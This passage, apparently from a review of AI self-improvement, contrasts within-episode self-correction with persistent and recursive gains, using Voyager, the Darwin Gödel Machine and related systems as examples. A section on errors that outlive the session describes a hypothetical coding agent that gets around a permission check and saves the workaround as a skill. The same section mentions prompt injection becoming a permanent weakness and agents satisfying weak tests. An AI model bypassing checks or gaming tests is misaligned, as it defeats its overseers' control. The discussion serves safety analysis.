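Voting fits the same description, because it brings out an answer that the model already tends to give. Training the model on the winning answers might make its first attempt about as accurate as voting. *Mind the Gap*, a workshop paper, likewise treats self-improvement as one mechanism that operates in training and at inference, and that depends largely on the gap between how well a model generates answers and how well it verifies them.

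A shared theory is useful, and it helps explain why researchers on one of these topics read papers on the other. But it explains how a system finds better answers, not where the system keeps them. The subscript in θᵢ shows that the weights in that method belong to one question, and the system resets them after answering it. Because the theory covers temporary and lasting changes equally well, it doesn't justify ignoring which of the two has occurred.

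The argument that "test-time" in a title tells readers what they are getting holds for Dong and colleagues, who tie their phrase to frozen weights. It fails elsewhere because "test-time" describes when a change happens and leaves open how long it lasts. Gao and colleagues' within-task mode includes Self-Refine, which keeps nothing, a method that updates the weights for one question and then resets them, and a model that writes instructions for its own fine-tuning and keeps the resulting weights. Niu and colleagues' test-time learning ranges from adapting to a single input to learning continually for as long as the system is deployed. Researchers also tend to drop the qualifier. Qu and colleagues write "at test time" in their introduction, but their subtitle is *Teaching Language Model Agents How to Self-Improve*.

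### The chess program

These arguments apply just as well to a chess program, and this is the main objection to the broad use.

A conventional chess program examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions it reaches with a fixed formula and keeps track of the best move so far. After one second, that move may be to capture a pawn. After ten, the program has found that the capture loses a rook four moves later, and it plays something else. It would be strange to say that the program improved itself in those ten seconds, even though it found a better move without help and its user only wants a good move. Given the same position tomorrow, it would start with the same formula and pick the same capture at first. Such programs store the positions they have analysed, but they typically clear them before a new game, much as an agent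 system clears its context.

One response is to accept that the chess program does improve itself. Niu and colleagues come close to this, since they count search and repeated sampling as self-improvement. The position is consistent, and no experiment could refute it, but it means that route planners and programs that calculate π to more digits also improve themselves. Computer scientists already call procedures that return better results the longer they run "anytime algorithms", and they call the language-model case "test-time scaling". If "self-improvement" means the same thing, it adds only an association with machines that design their successors.

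A second response is that a language model can criticise its work in words and act on the criticism, which a chess program can't do. This response has some merit, because a written diagnosis, unlike the score of a chess position, can transfer to another problem. Within an episode, though, the difference is smaller than it looks. *Reward Is Enough* (2025), which lists Self-Refine and Reflexion under "inference-time LLM self-improvement", concludes that in essence they "resemble language-guided search". Verma's small models did no better with real test output than with a bare notice of failure, so the improvement did not always come from the criticism. The response would also exclude voting, one of the methods that Dong and colleagues count, because voting involves no criticism.

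It might also matter whether a system is given extra time, like the chess program, or decides to continue, like an agent that notices its answer is poor and tries again. But many chess programs manage their own clocks and search for longer when their preferred move starts to look bad. Many language-model methods have less control over when they stop. Self-consistency, for example, draws a number of samples that the programmer fixed in advance.

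Yang and colleagues give the best response, which is that refinement is a stage in a process that does improve the system. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself and training its neural network to predict the moves its search had chosen. The search found better moves than the network would have picked alone, and training gave the network some of that advantage, which made the next search stronger. It is natural to say that AlphaZero improved itself. But this response justifies the term "self-improvement" only for systems that are trained on the results of their refinement. When the trained AlphaZero plays a match with its weights fixed, its search produces no lasting improvement, and neither does a deployed chatbot's revision of its own answer.

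Researchers may define a technical term as they like, so the objection doesn't prove the broad use wrong, but it means they can't justify that use by appealing to what people ordinarily mean by improving oneself.

### The stronger claim of recursion

Calling correction recursive self-improvement is a much stronger claim than calling it self-improvement, and most of these authors don't make it. It implies that the changes also affect how later improvements are made. Qu and colleagues use "recursive" in their title to mean that the model examines its previous attempt, then examines the next one. Yang and colleagues discuss systems that might pass human-level intelligence, and Gao and colleagues put "Artificial Super Intelligence" in their subtitle, but both associate that prospect with systems that keep learning, with refinement as one part of the process.

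Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, call their method "In-Context RSI" (recursive self-improvement), though it involves no training. The model solves a problem, then receives its full solution, described neutrally as a previous attempt, with an instruction to solve the problem independently. It repeats this several times, seeing only the latest solution each time, and the last answer is the one used. Average accuracy on five sets of competition maths problems rose from 34.8% to 39.7% for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, from 55.8% to 64.3% for one with 4 billion, and from 60.1% to 66.3% for one with 8 billion. The method also beat self-consistency while generating 68.6% fewer tokens. Wu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the improvements "last only for the current question".

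Repeated self-correction is far from recursive self-improvement because accuracy approaches a fixed limit. Suppose each round corrects a wrong answer with probability f, the fix rate, and spoils a right one with probability b, the break rate. If accuracy is p before a round, it is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f afterward. Accuracy rises as long as corrections outnumber spoiled answers, and it settles at f/(f + b).

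With an invented fix rate of 20% and break rate of 5%, a model that starts at 60% approaches 80% but never passes it. The top row of the table shows its first four attempts. The bottom row shows a hypothetical system whose fix rate rises from 20% in the first round of revision to 30% in the second and 40% in the third.

| Accuracy (invented figures) | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
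|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix rate stays at 20% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| Fix rate rises each round | 60.0% | 65.0% | 72.3% | 79.7% |

In the top row, each gain is three-quarters of the one before. The procedure is recursive in the programmer's sense, because each output becomes the next input, but the same model does the correcting at every step. The corrector itself improves only in the bottom row. Both rows are at 65% after one round, so a rising score isn't enough to distinguish them at that point. Evidence for the stronger claim would have to include the fix and break rates over several rounds.

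Wu and colleagues also have a training component, "In-Weight RSI", which writes the results of refinement into the weights and is meant to improve both the first answers and the refining. It has a better claim to the name. But in their theoretical analysis, repeated training moves the accuracy of first answers towards what the original model would have reached by refining forever, which is still 80% in the example above.

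## The case for requiring that the gain persist

In-Weight RSI, the training half of Wu and colleagues' method, produces a change that lasts after the episode ends. On the lasting-gain view, a system must do at least this much to count as self-improving. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of agents trained by trial and reward, makes the usual complaint that when systems only correct themselves in words, their improvements are "ephemeral and confined to a single session". Ren and colleagues have turned this complaint into a formal definition that can be used to check a particular system.

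### The agent as a pair

Ren and colleagues write an agent at time t as a pair:

𝒜ₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θₜ is the model's weights and Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, 𝒯ₜ, gₜ) is the scaffold, which consists of the standing prompts, the memory (with its rules for reading and writing), the tools and the remaining control logic. Xₜ is the temporary state of the current run, such as half-finished plans and the results of recent steps. It strongly influences what the agent does next, since the probability of an action a is π(a | Xₜ), where the policy π depends on θₜ and Σₜ. But the system typically discards Xₜ when the task is over, so Ren and colleagues leave it out of the pair (θₜ, Σₜ).

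They then define self-improvement as an operator, a rule that takes the agent as it is and returns the agent as it will be:

𝒜ₜ₊₁ = 𝒰(𝒜₁:ₜ, ℰ(π; Σₜ, 𝒞ₜ))

In the inner part, ℰ, the agent works in a task setting 𝒞ₜ, and this work produces a learning signal such as a test result, a critique or a proposed edit. The operator 𝒰 uses the signal to make a durable change to the weights or the scaffold. A durable change can still be reversed, because 𝒰 also receives all the earlier versions of the agent, 𝒜₁:ₜ, and can restore one if the change turns out badly. The change counts whether the agent edits its own files or only produces the data that a separate training program uses to update the weights.

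Take the programming agent from the first section, whose project fails its tests unless the computer's clock is set to a certain time zone. The agent's first draft fails. The error message enters Xₜ, the agent works out the cause, and its second draft passes. This is useful work, but it has changed only Xₜ, so after the reset

𝒜ₜ₊₁ = (θₜ, Σₜ) = 𝒜ₜ

The agent begins its next task on the project with the same pair and an empty X, so the corrected draft fails the definition.

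Now suppose that before the session ends the agent saves a short script, s, which sets the clock and then runs the tests. Its set of tools becomes 𝒯ₜ₊₁ = 𝒯ₜ ∪ {s}, which changes the scaffold, so

𝒜ₜ₊₁ = (θₜ, Σₜ₊₁) ≠ 𝒜ₜ

The next episode also begins with an empty X, but the policy is different, and if the agent finds the script it can skip the hour of investigation. Ren and colleagues call a saved update of this kind a skill. On their account, the agent improves when it saves the script, and running it next week is ordinary use.

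They also apply the definition to real systems. Their survey lists SWE-agent and Agentless, two well-known programs for fixing software bugs, as "non-self-improving baselines" because they may try repeatedly on one bug but by default keep nothing for the next. Live-SWE-agent meets the definition because it extends its own tools while it works. The survey is less clear about Self-Refine, which appears in its table of methods for improving prompts but is described in the text as "transient output correction".

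*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), another survey (not yet peer-reviewed), also requires updates to persist, and it is stricter about who makes them. On its five-level scale, a system that proposes changes to itself but relies on people to check and apply them is at the second level, which the survey treats as a precursor to self-improvement. Self-improvement begins at the third level, where the system proposes, applies and validates its own changes.

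### A library of Minecraft skills

Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is an early and unusually clear example of a system that keeps what it learns. Minecraft players explore a large world, collect materials and craft them into better tools, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built the agent on GPT-4, which they could reach only through OpenAI's API. They couldn't change the model's weights, so anything the agent kept had to go into the scaffold.

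In Voyager, a game-playing agent, GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's current situation and writes a program to carry it out. The system runs the program, then shows the model any error messages along with what happened in the game. A second GPT-4 instance judges whether the agent has completed the task and suggests a remedy if it hasn't. The agent gets up to four rounds before it moves on to another task. These rounds are within-episode correction, but when the second instance confirms success, the system saves the program to a skill library under a name such as craftStoneShovel().

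The library stores each skill as a program, along with an embedding of its description, which is a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a new task comes up, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving it. The system combines this suggestion with feedback from the game, finds the five skills whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the result, and puts their code in GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 can then call an old skill from inside a new one, and its prompt includes an instruction to write general functions that can be reused this way.

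Wang and colleagues ran Voyager without its library to measure what the library contributed. Both versions reached wooden tools in six or seven rounds of prompting, and the version without the library reached stone tools slightly sooner (9 rounds against 11). The full system reached iron tools sooner (21 rounds against 29). Only the full system reached diamond tools, but it did so in just one run out of three, which is weak evidence. Over the whole run, the version without the library tended to level off while the full system kept finding new items, as one would expect if later skills build on earlier ones.

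A further test was better suited to measuring persistence. An agent that already carries an iron pickaxe can do more than one that doesn't, but the pickaxe belongs to the game world and isn't an improvement in the agent. Wang and colleagues therefore emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a newly generated world and gave it four tasks it hadn't seen, with a limit of 50 rounds. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a popular general-purpose agent of the time.

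| Rounds of prompting needed (successful runs out of three) | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | none (0) |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) |

AutoGPT alone failed every time. Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs with its library and in 11 of 12 without it, so most of its advantage over AutoGPT came from other parts of the system. The library mainly saved time, cutting the number of rounds by a fifth to a half. This gain persisted after a reset that removed everything else the agent had acquired, though with three runs per task the sizes are rough.

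The last column shows that a lasting gain isn't enough by itself to count as self-improvement. AutoGPT went from no successes to four, and it would keep that gain as long as it kept the library. But another agent did the learning, so AutoGPT did not improve itself.

### Gains that can build on each other

If a gain is lost at the reset, the next gain starts from the same place, as the corrector's did every week. Voyager keeps its gains, so they can add up. For example, a program that crafts an iron pickaxe can call the programs that mine the ore and smelt it.

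Some researchers think "self-improvement" should mean gains that build up within a single task. *AREX-2* (2026) defines it as an agent's ability to turn more rounds on a task into a better solution, and describes this as "test-time scaling within a single task". The agent's total gain depends on how much each productive round adds and how many rounds it can manage before it stalls. This may be the ability that matters most to someone with one very hard problem. But the gain is measured from a fixed initial score, and nothing the agent achieves on one task raises its initial score on the next.

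Keeping changes allows gains to accumulate but doesn't guarantee that they will, because mistakes can accumulate too. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) had an agent write a lesson (a rule, a reminder or a correction to its behaviour) after each episode and add the lessons to its memory one by one. Mistakes could accumulate, especially when the only test for keeping a lesson was whether it helped on the episode it came from.

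### Getting the cost back

A lasting gain can also make up for the computation needed to produce it. Ren and colleagues make this point about training, where the computation for a single update is spread over all the system's later tasks. Voting and revision require extra computation for every question, as the earlier figures for PaLM showed.

Voyager's results allow a rough estimate of how many tasks it takes for a library to save as many rounds as were spent building it. Averaged over the four tasks in the new world, the full system needed 19 rounds and the version without a library about 30, so the library saved nearly 11 rounds per task. The main runs lasted 160 rounds. If building the library took that long, the savings would match it after about 15 such tasks. The estimate leaves out the computation used to read five stored programs in each prompt. It also counts all 160 rounds as time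 spent building the library, although the agent was exploring and collecting items throughout.

This argument applies only if there are later tasks. A person who wants one golden sword and will never play again has no need for the library. So the argument doesn't show that lasting gains are always worth more than temporary ones. It shows that they differ in kind, because the work behind a lasting gain also helps with later tasks, while the work behind a temporary gain has to be repeated for each one. Using a single word for both makes it unclear which kind a system offers.

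### Errors that outlive the session

The strongest reason to distinguish self-correction from lasting self-improvement is that a failure the agent retains can affect its later work. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. The first agent uses the workaround, gives an unsafe response and keeps nothing. The second saves it as a reusable skill. The skill earns a high score because it gets the task done, so the agent uses it again, and a model trained on records of that work may learn the same shortcut.

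The initial mistake is the same in both cases. In the first, ending the session stops the agent from repeating it, though it doesn't undo any damage already done, which could be serious. In the second, somebody has to find the skill, delete it, and then look for everything that derives from it. Deleting the original may not be enough if the agent has built other skills on it, and it isn't enough if the shortcut has reached a model's weights. Ren and colleagues similarly warn that prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, is a one-off exploit against an agent that forgets but can become a permanent weakness in one that saves what it learns.

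This can happen without anyone attacking the agent. An agent that summarises a workaround for later use may leave out the detail that made it safe in a test environment.

Gong and colleagues use three dimensions to describe how far a system has moved from the first agent towards something more worrying. Persistence is how long an update's effects last, whether for one episode or into later sessions or versions of the system. Mutable scope is what the system can change, which may be only its outputs or may include its stored files, its weights and the procedures that produce its updates. Loop closure is how much of the process (setting tasks, getting feedback, choosing changes and committing them) the system carries out without outside help.

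Persistence, scope and loop closure don't have to increase together. An agent that rewrites its own code every night, subject to an engineer's approval, would score high on persistence and scope but lower on loop closure. A chatbot that drafts, criticises and revises without human oversight has a closed loop but no persistence.

Gong and colleagues use the dimensions to separate three forms of improvement. Local improvement revises behaviour within an episode and retains nothing. Persistent system adaptation carries updates into later interactions. Recursive development changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or accept future updates. In the three-agent example, the corrector shows the first form, the note-taker the second and the note-reviser the third.

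Gong and colleagues still call the first form "improvement", so their paper doesn't support reserving the word for lasting gains. Their comparison of two coding agents is a thought experiment, not a measurement. But it shows that an agent that keeps its changes needs oversight that an agent without lasting changes doesn't. Its operators have to check what it stores as well as what it does, and be able to trace and undo a stored change. A buyer of a product labelled "self-improving" needs to know whether it requires this oversight.

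### Does a saved postcode count?

One objection is that the requirement is too broad. Suppose a shopping assistant asks a customer for her postcode, saves it, and fills it in correctly on every later order. In the notation above, its memory has changed from mₜ to mₜ₊₁, the change is durable, and it came from the agent's own interaction with a customer. The assistant also does better in later episodes because of what it saved. It therefore seems to meet every condition, even though a web browser's autofill does the same thing.

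One could accept that software improves slightly when it stores a customer's address, just as a shop assistant who remembers a regular customer's address is slightly better at serving her. On this view, the example seems silly only because the gain is so small, and a definition doesn't have to exclude small gains.

Another reply is to count only abilities and not facts, but the distinction is hard to apply. For example, it is also a fact that a project's tests need a certain time zone, and knowing it saves an agent an hour per session. Ren and colleagues' definition does not separate the two, because it allows a skill to take the form of a memory entry, as well as a tool, an instruction or a change to the weights.

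Their chapter on memory suggests a better one. They contrast self-improving agents with systems that only log what they receive, and they expect a self-improving agent to keep assessing what is worth storing, reorganise it and remove what is out of date. An assistant that appends postcodes to a list does none of this. However, the condition appears in their discussion but not in their equations, so a reader who applies only the formal definition would have to count the postcode assistant as self-improving.

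The most practical reply is to test how widely the gain applies. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring improvement on tasks that don't overlap with those that produced it. The saved postcode wouldn't help with orders from other customers, while Voyager's library still helped with new tasks in a new world. The postcode would help with future orders from the same customer, so the result depends on which tasks the test includes. That is a reason to state the range of a gain along with its size, for example "better at this customer's orders" or "better at tasks of this kind in any Minecraft world".

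Given these replies, the requirement still holds as a minimum. It separates the corrector, which ends each week exactly as it began, from agents that have changed at least slightly by then. It doesn't measure how impressive the change is, and the L0 to L3 scale described earlier wouldn't help, since it would put both Voyager's library and the postcode at L1 at most.

### Changes that last without helping

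A more serious objection is that, in the formal definition, the operator 𝒰 makes a durable change but the new agent doesn't have to be better than the old one. The faulty note that misled the Claude agent in *Pokémon Red* was also a durable change, and it would be odd to call that self-improvement.

Gong and colleagues leave the gap open on purpose. In their version of the equation, a system generates a set of candidate changes, selects one (Δₜ*), and commits it:

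Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ*)

Here S is the persistent state of the system, and they state that accepted changes to it need not improve capability or safety. This suits their purpose of studying updates that go wrong, but a definition of *improvement* must require more than a persistent change.

One remedy is to require that persistent updates enhance the system's "capabilities and behaviors", as *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* does. The process it describes includes evaluating candidate changes before integrating them. The paper doesn't require every step to be a gain, because some changes may help only later.

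Ren and colleagues offer a safeguard for agents that rewrite their own code. A verifier, such as a suite of tests, checks each proposed scaffold, and the system adopts it only if it passes. This catches changes that break something. But a program can pass all its tests and be no better than before, and an agent may learn to satisfy a weak test without doing the job. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that different parts of a system propose and accept changes.

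One drawback of building success into the definition is that nobody can say whether a system is self-improving until somebody has tested it, and the answer might change with the test. By contrast, Ren and colleagues could sort SWE-agent from Live-SWE-agent by looking at how each one works. In ordinary English, "self-improvement" can describe an attempt as well as a success, as when people take evening classes for self-improvement and then fail the exam. But readers normally take a report of a self-improving agent as a claim of success, so the researchers who make that claim should have to show it. The term "persistent gain" already requires that the change helped.

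A change can help on some tasks and harm others. *When Should Agents Remember?* compared an agent with and without each new lesson in four situations: the original episode and its close neighbours, new cases that the lesson was meant to cover, cases that only looked similar, and tasks the agent had already solved. Many lessons helped on the new cases but hurt performance on the cases that only looked similar. Broad, vague lessons did considerably more harm than specific ones, and narrowing the conditions under which a lesson applied fixed many of the harmful ones.

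Suppose a lesson raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on the cases it was meant for and lowers it from 60% to 45% on cases that only look similar (these figures are invented). If a share s of the affected cases are the intended kind, the net change in accuracy is 10s − 15(1 − s) percentage points, which is positive only when s is above 0.6. Two researchers could then test the same agent with the same lesson and reach opposite conclusions because one used more lookalike cases.

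*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that can change its own weights. The paper calls this "the easy part" and says the hard part is keeping only the changes that hold. Each changed agent competes with the previous night's version on the same tasks and random seeds, so that neither gets an easier set. In one case, the agent's own small tests showed a rise in completed tasks, but a reserved set of tasks didn't confirm it, and the agent went by the reserved set. In the final measurement, over thousands of episodes on tasks held back from the agent, the edited version completed 45.2% and the unedited version 41.6%. The edited version also did better in rooms where the agent had never practised.

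## The case for requiring that the gain be inherited

The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* tests each new version of itself against the previous night's, so its gains can add up. It could do this for a year without getting better at finding improvements. On the inherited-gain view, what a system keeps must also help it produce its next gain.

### Two meanings of inheritance

"Inherited" can mean that later versions receive a copy of the change. When the programming agent saves its script for setting the clock, every later version has the script. It can also mean that the change alters how the system makes later changes. Suppose the same agent can edit a file only by rewriting all of it, which often damages something. If it writes a tool that replaces a single line and uses that tool on its own code, its later attempts to improve itself should go wrong less often.

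Voyager passes on its Minecraft skills only by copying, since it learns its last skill the same way it learned its first.

Han and colleagues express the distinction in two equations:

xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ), where φₜ determines how U works

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

Here x is the learner, which holds the system's abilities; φ is the improver; and D is the experience from the current round. In the first equation, the improver uses D to update the learner, and in the second, the system revises the improver itself. If φ never changes, the system learns by a fixed process, however much x improves.

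Their example is a robot that learns to grasp objects. Training on its failed attempts changes x. If the system also detects that it has too few examples of objects slipping, changes its rule for collecting practice data, and keeps the new rule, it has changed φ. Whether a component belongs to the learner or the improver depends on its use. A model that predicts what will happen next is part of the learner when the robot plans with it, and part of the improver when it generates training data.

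Authors differ on which meaning they require. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, any durable change is enough, so copying suffices. Han and colleagues call changes that a system generates and retains "self-evolution", and reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also revise the improver. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) set the strictest requirement. In *Position*, which argues a case instead of reporting experiments, they hold that an agent is truly self-improving only if it can evaluate and adapt its own learning process. The idea is older than language models. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, from 2003, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for useful rewrites.

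### Lewontin's conditions and an archive of agents

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed inheritance as one of three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary in their traits, the variations must affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits. He pointed out that the conditions don't mention genes, so anything that meets them can evolve.

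Breeders measure the third condition, heritability, with the equation R = h²S. S is how far the selected parents exceed the population average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritability, which ranges from 0 to 1. If a farmer saves seed from plants 10 cm taller than average and the next crop is 4 cm taller than that average, h² is 0.4. If h² is zero, choosing the tallest plants every year does not make the crop taller.

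Answers within an episode easily meet the first two conditions, variation and selection. Forty answers to a maths problem vary, and a vote selects one. Revising a draft even involves some inheritance, since the second draft keeps most of the first. But this inheritance stops when the episode resets, so a corrected answer passes nothing on to later episodes.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system whose agents do have descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each rewrite on coding tasks, whereas Schmidhuber's machine would accept a rewrite only after proving that it was beneficial, which is impossible in practice for most changes. The DGM began with a single agent, which ran on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the system chose a parent from an archive of all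 previous agents. The parent examined records of its own performance, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its code.

The archive meets all three of Lewontin's conditions:

- **Variation.** Agents have different tools and working procedures. Unlike random mutations, these differences come from attempts to fix observed weaknesses.
- **Differences in success.** An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score on the coding tasks. The chance falls with the number of children it already has, so that the search doesn't keep returning to one favourite, but it never reaches zero.
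- **Inheritance.** Each child starts with its parent's code plus one modification. The archive admits only agents that run and can still edit code, because others could not have children of their own.

The best agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that the system always built on its latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder and the results were worse.

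Among other features, the DGM gave its agents the ability to attempt a task several times and have another model choose the best solution. This is correction within an episode, but because the DGM saved the procedure in the scaffold, later agents inherited it, though not the answers it produced.

Lewontin's conditions require only copying, however, so they can be met even if the method of making changes never improves. A breeder, for example, can produce faster and faster dogs for thirty years without learning anything new about breeding. Zhang and colleagues also tested this case by having the original agent make every modification while the modified agents accumulated in the archive. The agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off, and the full system overtook them.

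Zhang and colleagues reason that rewriting one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that becomes a better programmer also becomes better at rewriting itself. They call this a key assumption. Even if it holds, only part of the DGM's improver evolves. The agent that rewrites the code can change, but the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents are fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026), a later paper with the same first author, adds that the DGM generates its instructions for self-improvement with a fixed, handcrafted mechanism, and proposes a system that can also edit the part that plans the modifications.

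### The evidence each level requires

The earlier comparison of three agents used Han and colleagues' scale from L0 to L3. The table lists the evidence each level requires, with the grasping robot as an example.

| Level | Claim | Minimum evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Task-local adaptation | Feedback changes the current attempt, and the system discards the change at the stated reset | The robot tightens its grip when an object slips |
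| L1 | Persistent capability gain | Something the system kept improves later, independent attempts | After training on its failures, the robot drops fewer objects |
| L2 | Inherited process revision | The system revises part of its own improvement process, keeps the revision and uses it in a later update | The system changes which objects it practises on, then trains with the new rule |
| L3 | Verified improver gain | From the same starting learner, the revised process gives larger gains than the old one, with matched resources and independent tests | Two identical robots practise for equal time under the old and new rules, and the one with the new rule learns more |

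The levels apply to a claim about one configuration under one test, and they don't rank systems by intelligence or autonomy. A clumsy robot that has revised its training rule may be at L2 while one with impressive skills is at L1.

L2 needs records that link a revision to its later use. A long list of self-edits isn't enough, since many edits may have no effect. A growing archive isn't enough either. Han and colleagues give the example of POET, which stores environments paired with the policies that solve them and uses old solutions as starting points for new ones. Its collection can grow indefinitely while the procedure for growing it stays the same.

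For L3, they define the gain G of an improver φ as

G(φ) = J(learner after φ has worked on it) − J(starting learner)

where J is the score on independent tasks. The quantity of interest is ΔG, the average of G(φ′) − G(φ), where φ′ is the revised improver and φ the old one. In the invented example at the start, both note-keeping agents began week two at 66%. The old way of taking notes took the agent to 71% and the revised way to 75%, so the gains are 5 and 9 points and ΔG is 4.

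ΔG can be positive even when both agents have got worse. If they had fallen from 66% to 60% and 63%, for example, ΔG would be 3 points. Han and colleagues therefore also require the revised process to produce a positive gain of its own. They recommend two kinds of comparison. Giving both improvers the same data shows which one uses experience better. Letting each collect its own data, within equal limits, also captures any gain from having learned to find better data.

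The scale was written for robots, and its list of resources to match includes robot time, human help, energy and resets. Most of the robot results in Han and colleagues' survey show better performance without a comparison of improvers. For example, a system called RoboCoach raised success on three robot-arm tasks from 13.3% to 75.0%, using 150 extra human demonstrations over three rounds. A version that spread its practice evenly reached only 30.0%, so the choice of what to practise mattered a lot. But this doesn't show that the system had revised how it chose and learned faster as a result. Han and colleagues also suggest testing whether different readers would assign a system to the same level.

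Software makes some of this easier, because a researcher can copy an agent exactly and a program doesn't wear out. But a coding agent that edits itself uses the same files to do tasks and to make improvements, so x and φ are hard to separate. One research group has approached this problem by studying agents' descendants, and another by freezing the editor.

### Whether good agents have good descendants

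If a better programmer is better at rewriting itself, agents with high scores should tend to have successful descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, checked whether they do. They borrowed the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade", meaning an ancestor together with all its descendants, and defined the clade-metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a as

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over every agent a′ in a's clade when the search ends

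where U is an agent's success rate on the coding tasks and E is the average over the ways the search could go. An agent with a high CMP is likely to have at least one excellent descendant, or to be excellent itself.

Nobody can observe this value during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling the results so far from all the clade's members. Here are two agents, each with two children, all tested on 60 tasks.

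| Tasks solved out of 60 (invented figures) | Parent | First child | Second child | Parent's own score | Clade's pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 24 | 21 | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| Agent B | 25 | 33 | 35 | 41.7% | 51.7% |

A search guided by the parent's own score extends agent A, while HGM usually extends agent B. For each clade, HGM randomly draws a plausible success rate, from a wider range when the clade has fewer results, and it extends the agent whose clade has the highest draw. It does this rather than take the highest pooled score because a clade with few results may have been unlucky.

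The performance measures that guide the DGM and SICA, another self-editing coding agent, correlated only weakly with metaproductivity, at between 0.27 and 0.44 on the two benchmarks. The highest correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (0.44² ≈ 0.19). HGM's estimate correlated at 0.78 and 0.63, but it uses the descendants' own results, so the low figures are more informative. Noise in the scores may explain some of the weakness, but the low correlations suggest that the DGM's key assumption is at best a rough guide.

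Searching by clade also produced better agents. On SWE-bench Verified, HGM's best agent reached 56.7% with 2.38 times less allocated computing time, while the best agent from the other two methods reached 53.3%. Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the true CMP could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that searching for proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent's performance matters.

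However, metaproductivity combines both meanings of inheritance. Agent B's children may do well because they received a copy of a good file viewer or because B is skilled at modifying code, and either would raise B's CMP. To measure how much editing skill contributes, researchers have to let changes accumulate while keeping the editing agent the same.

### A fixed improver against an evolving one

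Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) ran this comparison in *SelfSearch*. In their method, an agent edits a copy of its own code, and the edited copy then does the next round of editing. The agents never see a coding benchmark during the search. They work from records of earlier editing sessions, which show what a previous agent tried, which commands failed and what it changed. Two lineages run side by side for ten generations and can read each other's records. Yang and colleagues instructed the capability lineage to develop missing tools and the adaptive lineage to get better at changing course when a plan fails.

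One tool shows a change in how the agents improved themselves, almost separate from any change in how they did coding tasks. In generation 6, the adaptive lineage of the GPT agents wrote a program for reading the long records of earlier sessions. In generation 7, it used this reader to study the other lineage's record before copying a text-search tool from it. Using the reader also revealed that several short excerpts together could still make a response too long, and later generations added an overall limit and filters. Neither of the final GPT agents used the reader on any of the 269 coding tasks that Yang and colleagues checked, so it helped the agents only to improve themselves.

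In the fixed-improver condition, the original agent did all the editing. It read the records and edited the newest version in each lineage, so changes still accumulated, but it never adopted them itself. Yang and colleagues tested the final agents on 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in one setting and DeepSeek-V4 models in the other. In both, a stronger model did the editing and a cheaper one did the tasks.

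| Success on 120 tasks | GPT, capability | GPT, adaptive | GPT, mean | DeepSeek, capability | DeepSeek, adaptive | DeepSeek, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Fixed improver | 73.3% | 75.8% | 74.6% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Evolving improver | 77.5% | 75.0% | 76.2% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

Fixing the improver lowered scores by an average of 1.7 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek. The exception is GPT's adaptive lineage, in which the fixed improver scored slightly higher, 75.8% against 75.0%, a difference of one task.

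The averages also come from few tasks. Across the two lineages, the evolving improver's agents solved 183 of 240 attempts with GPT, and the fixed improver's solved 179. With DeepSeek, the totals were 208 and 201. If these were independent samples, the gaps of 1.7 and 2.9 points would have standard errors of about 3.9 and 3.2 points, larger than the gaps themselves. Testing both on the same tasks should reduce that uncertainty somewhat. But Yang and colleagues ran each search only once per setting, and a second search might have produced quite different tools. They write that further work should examine how consistently the gains arise.

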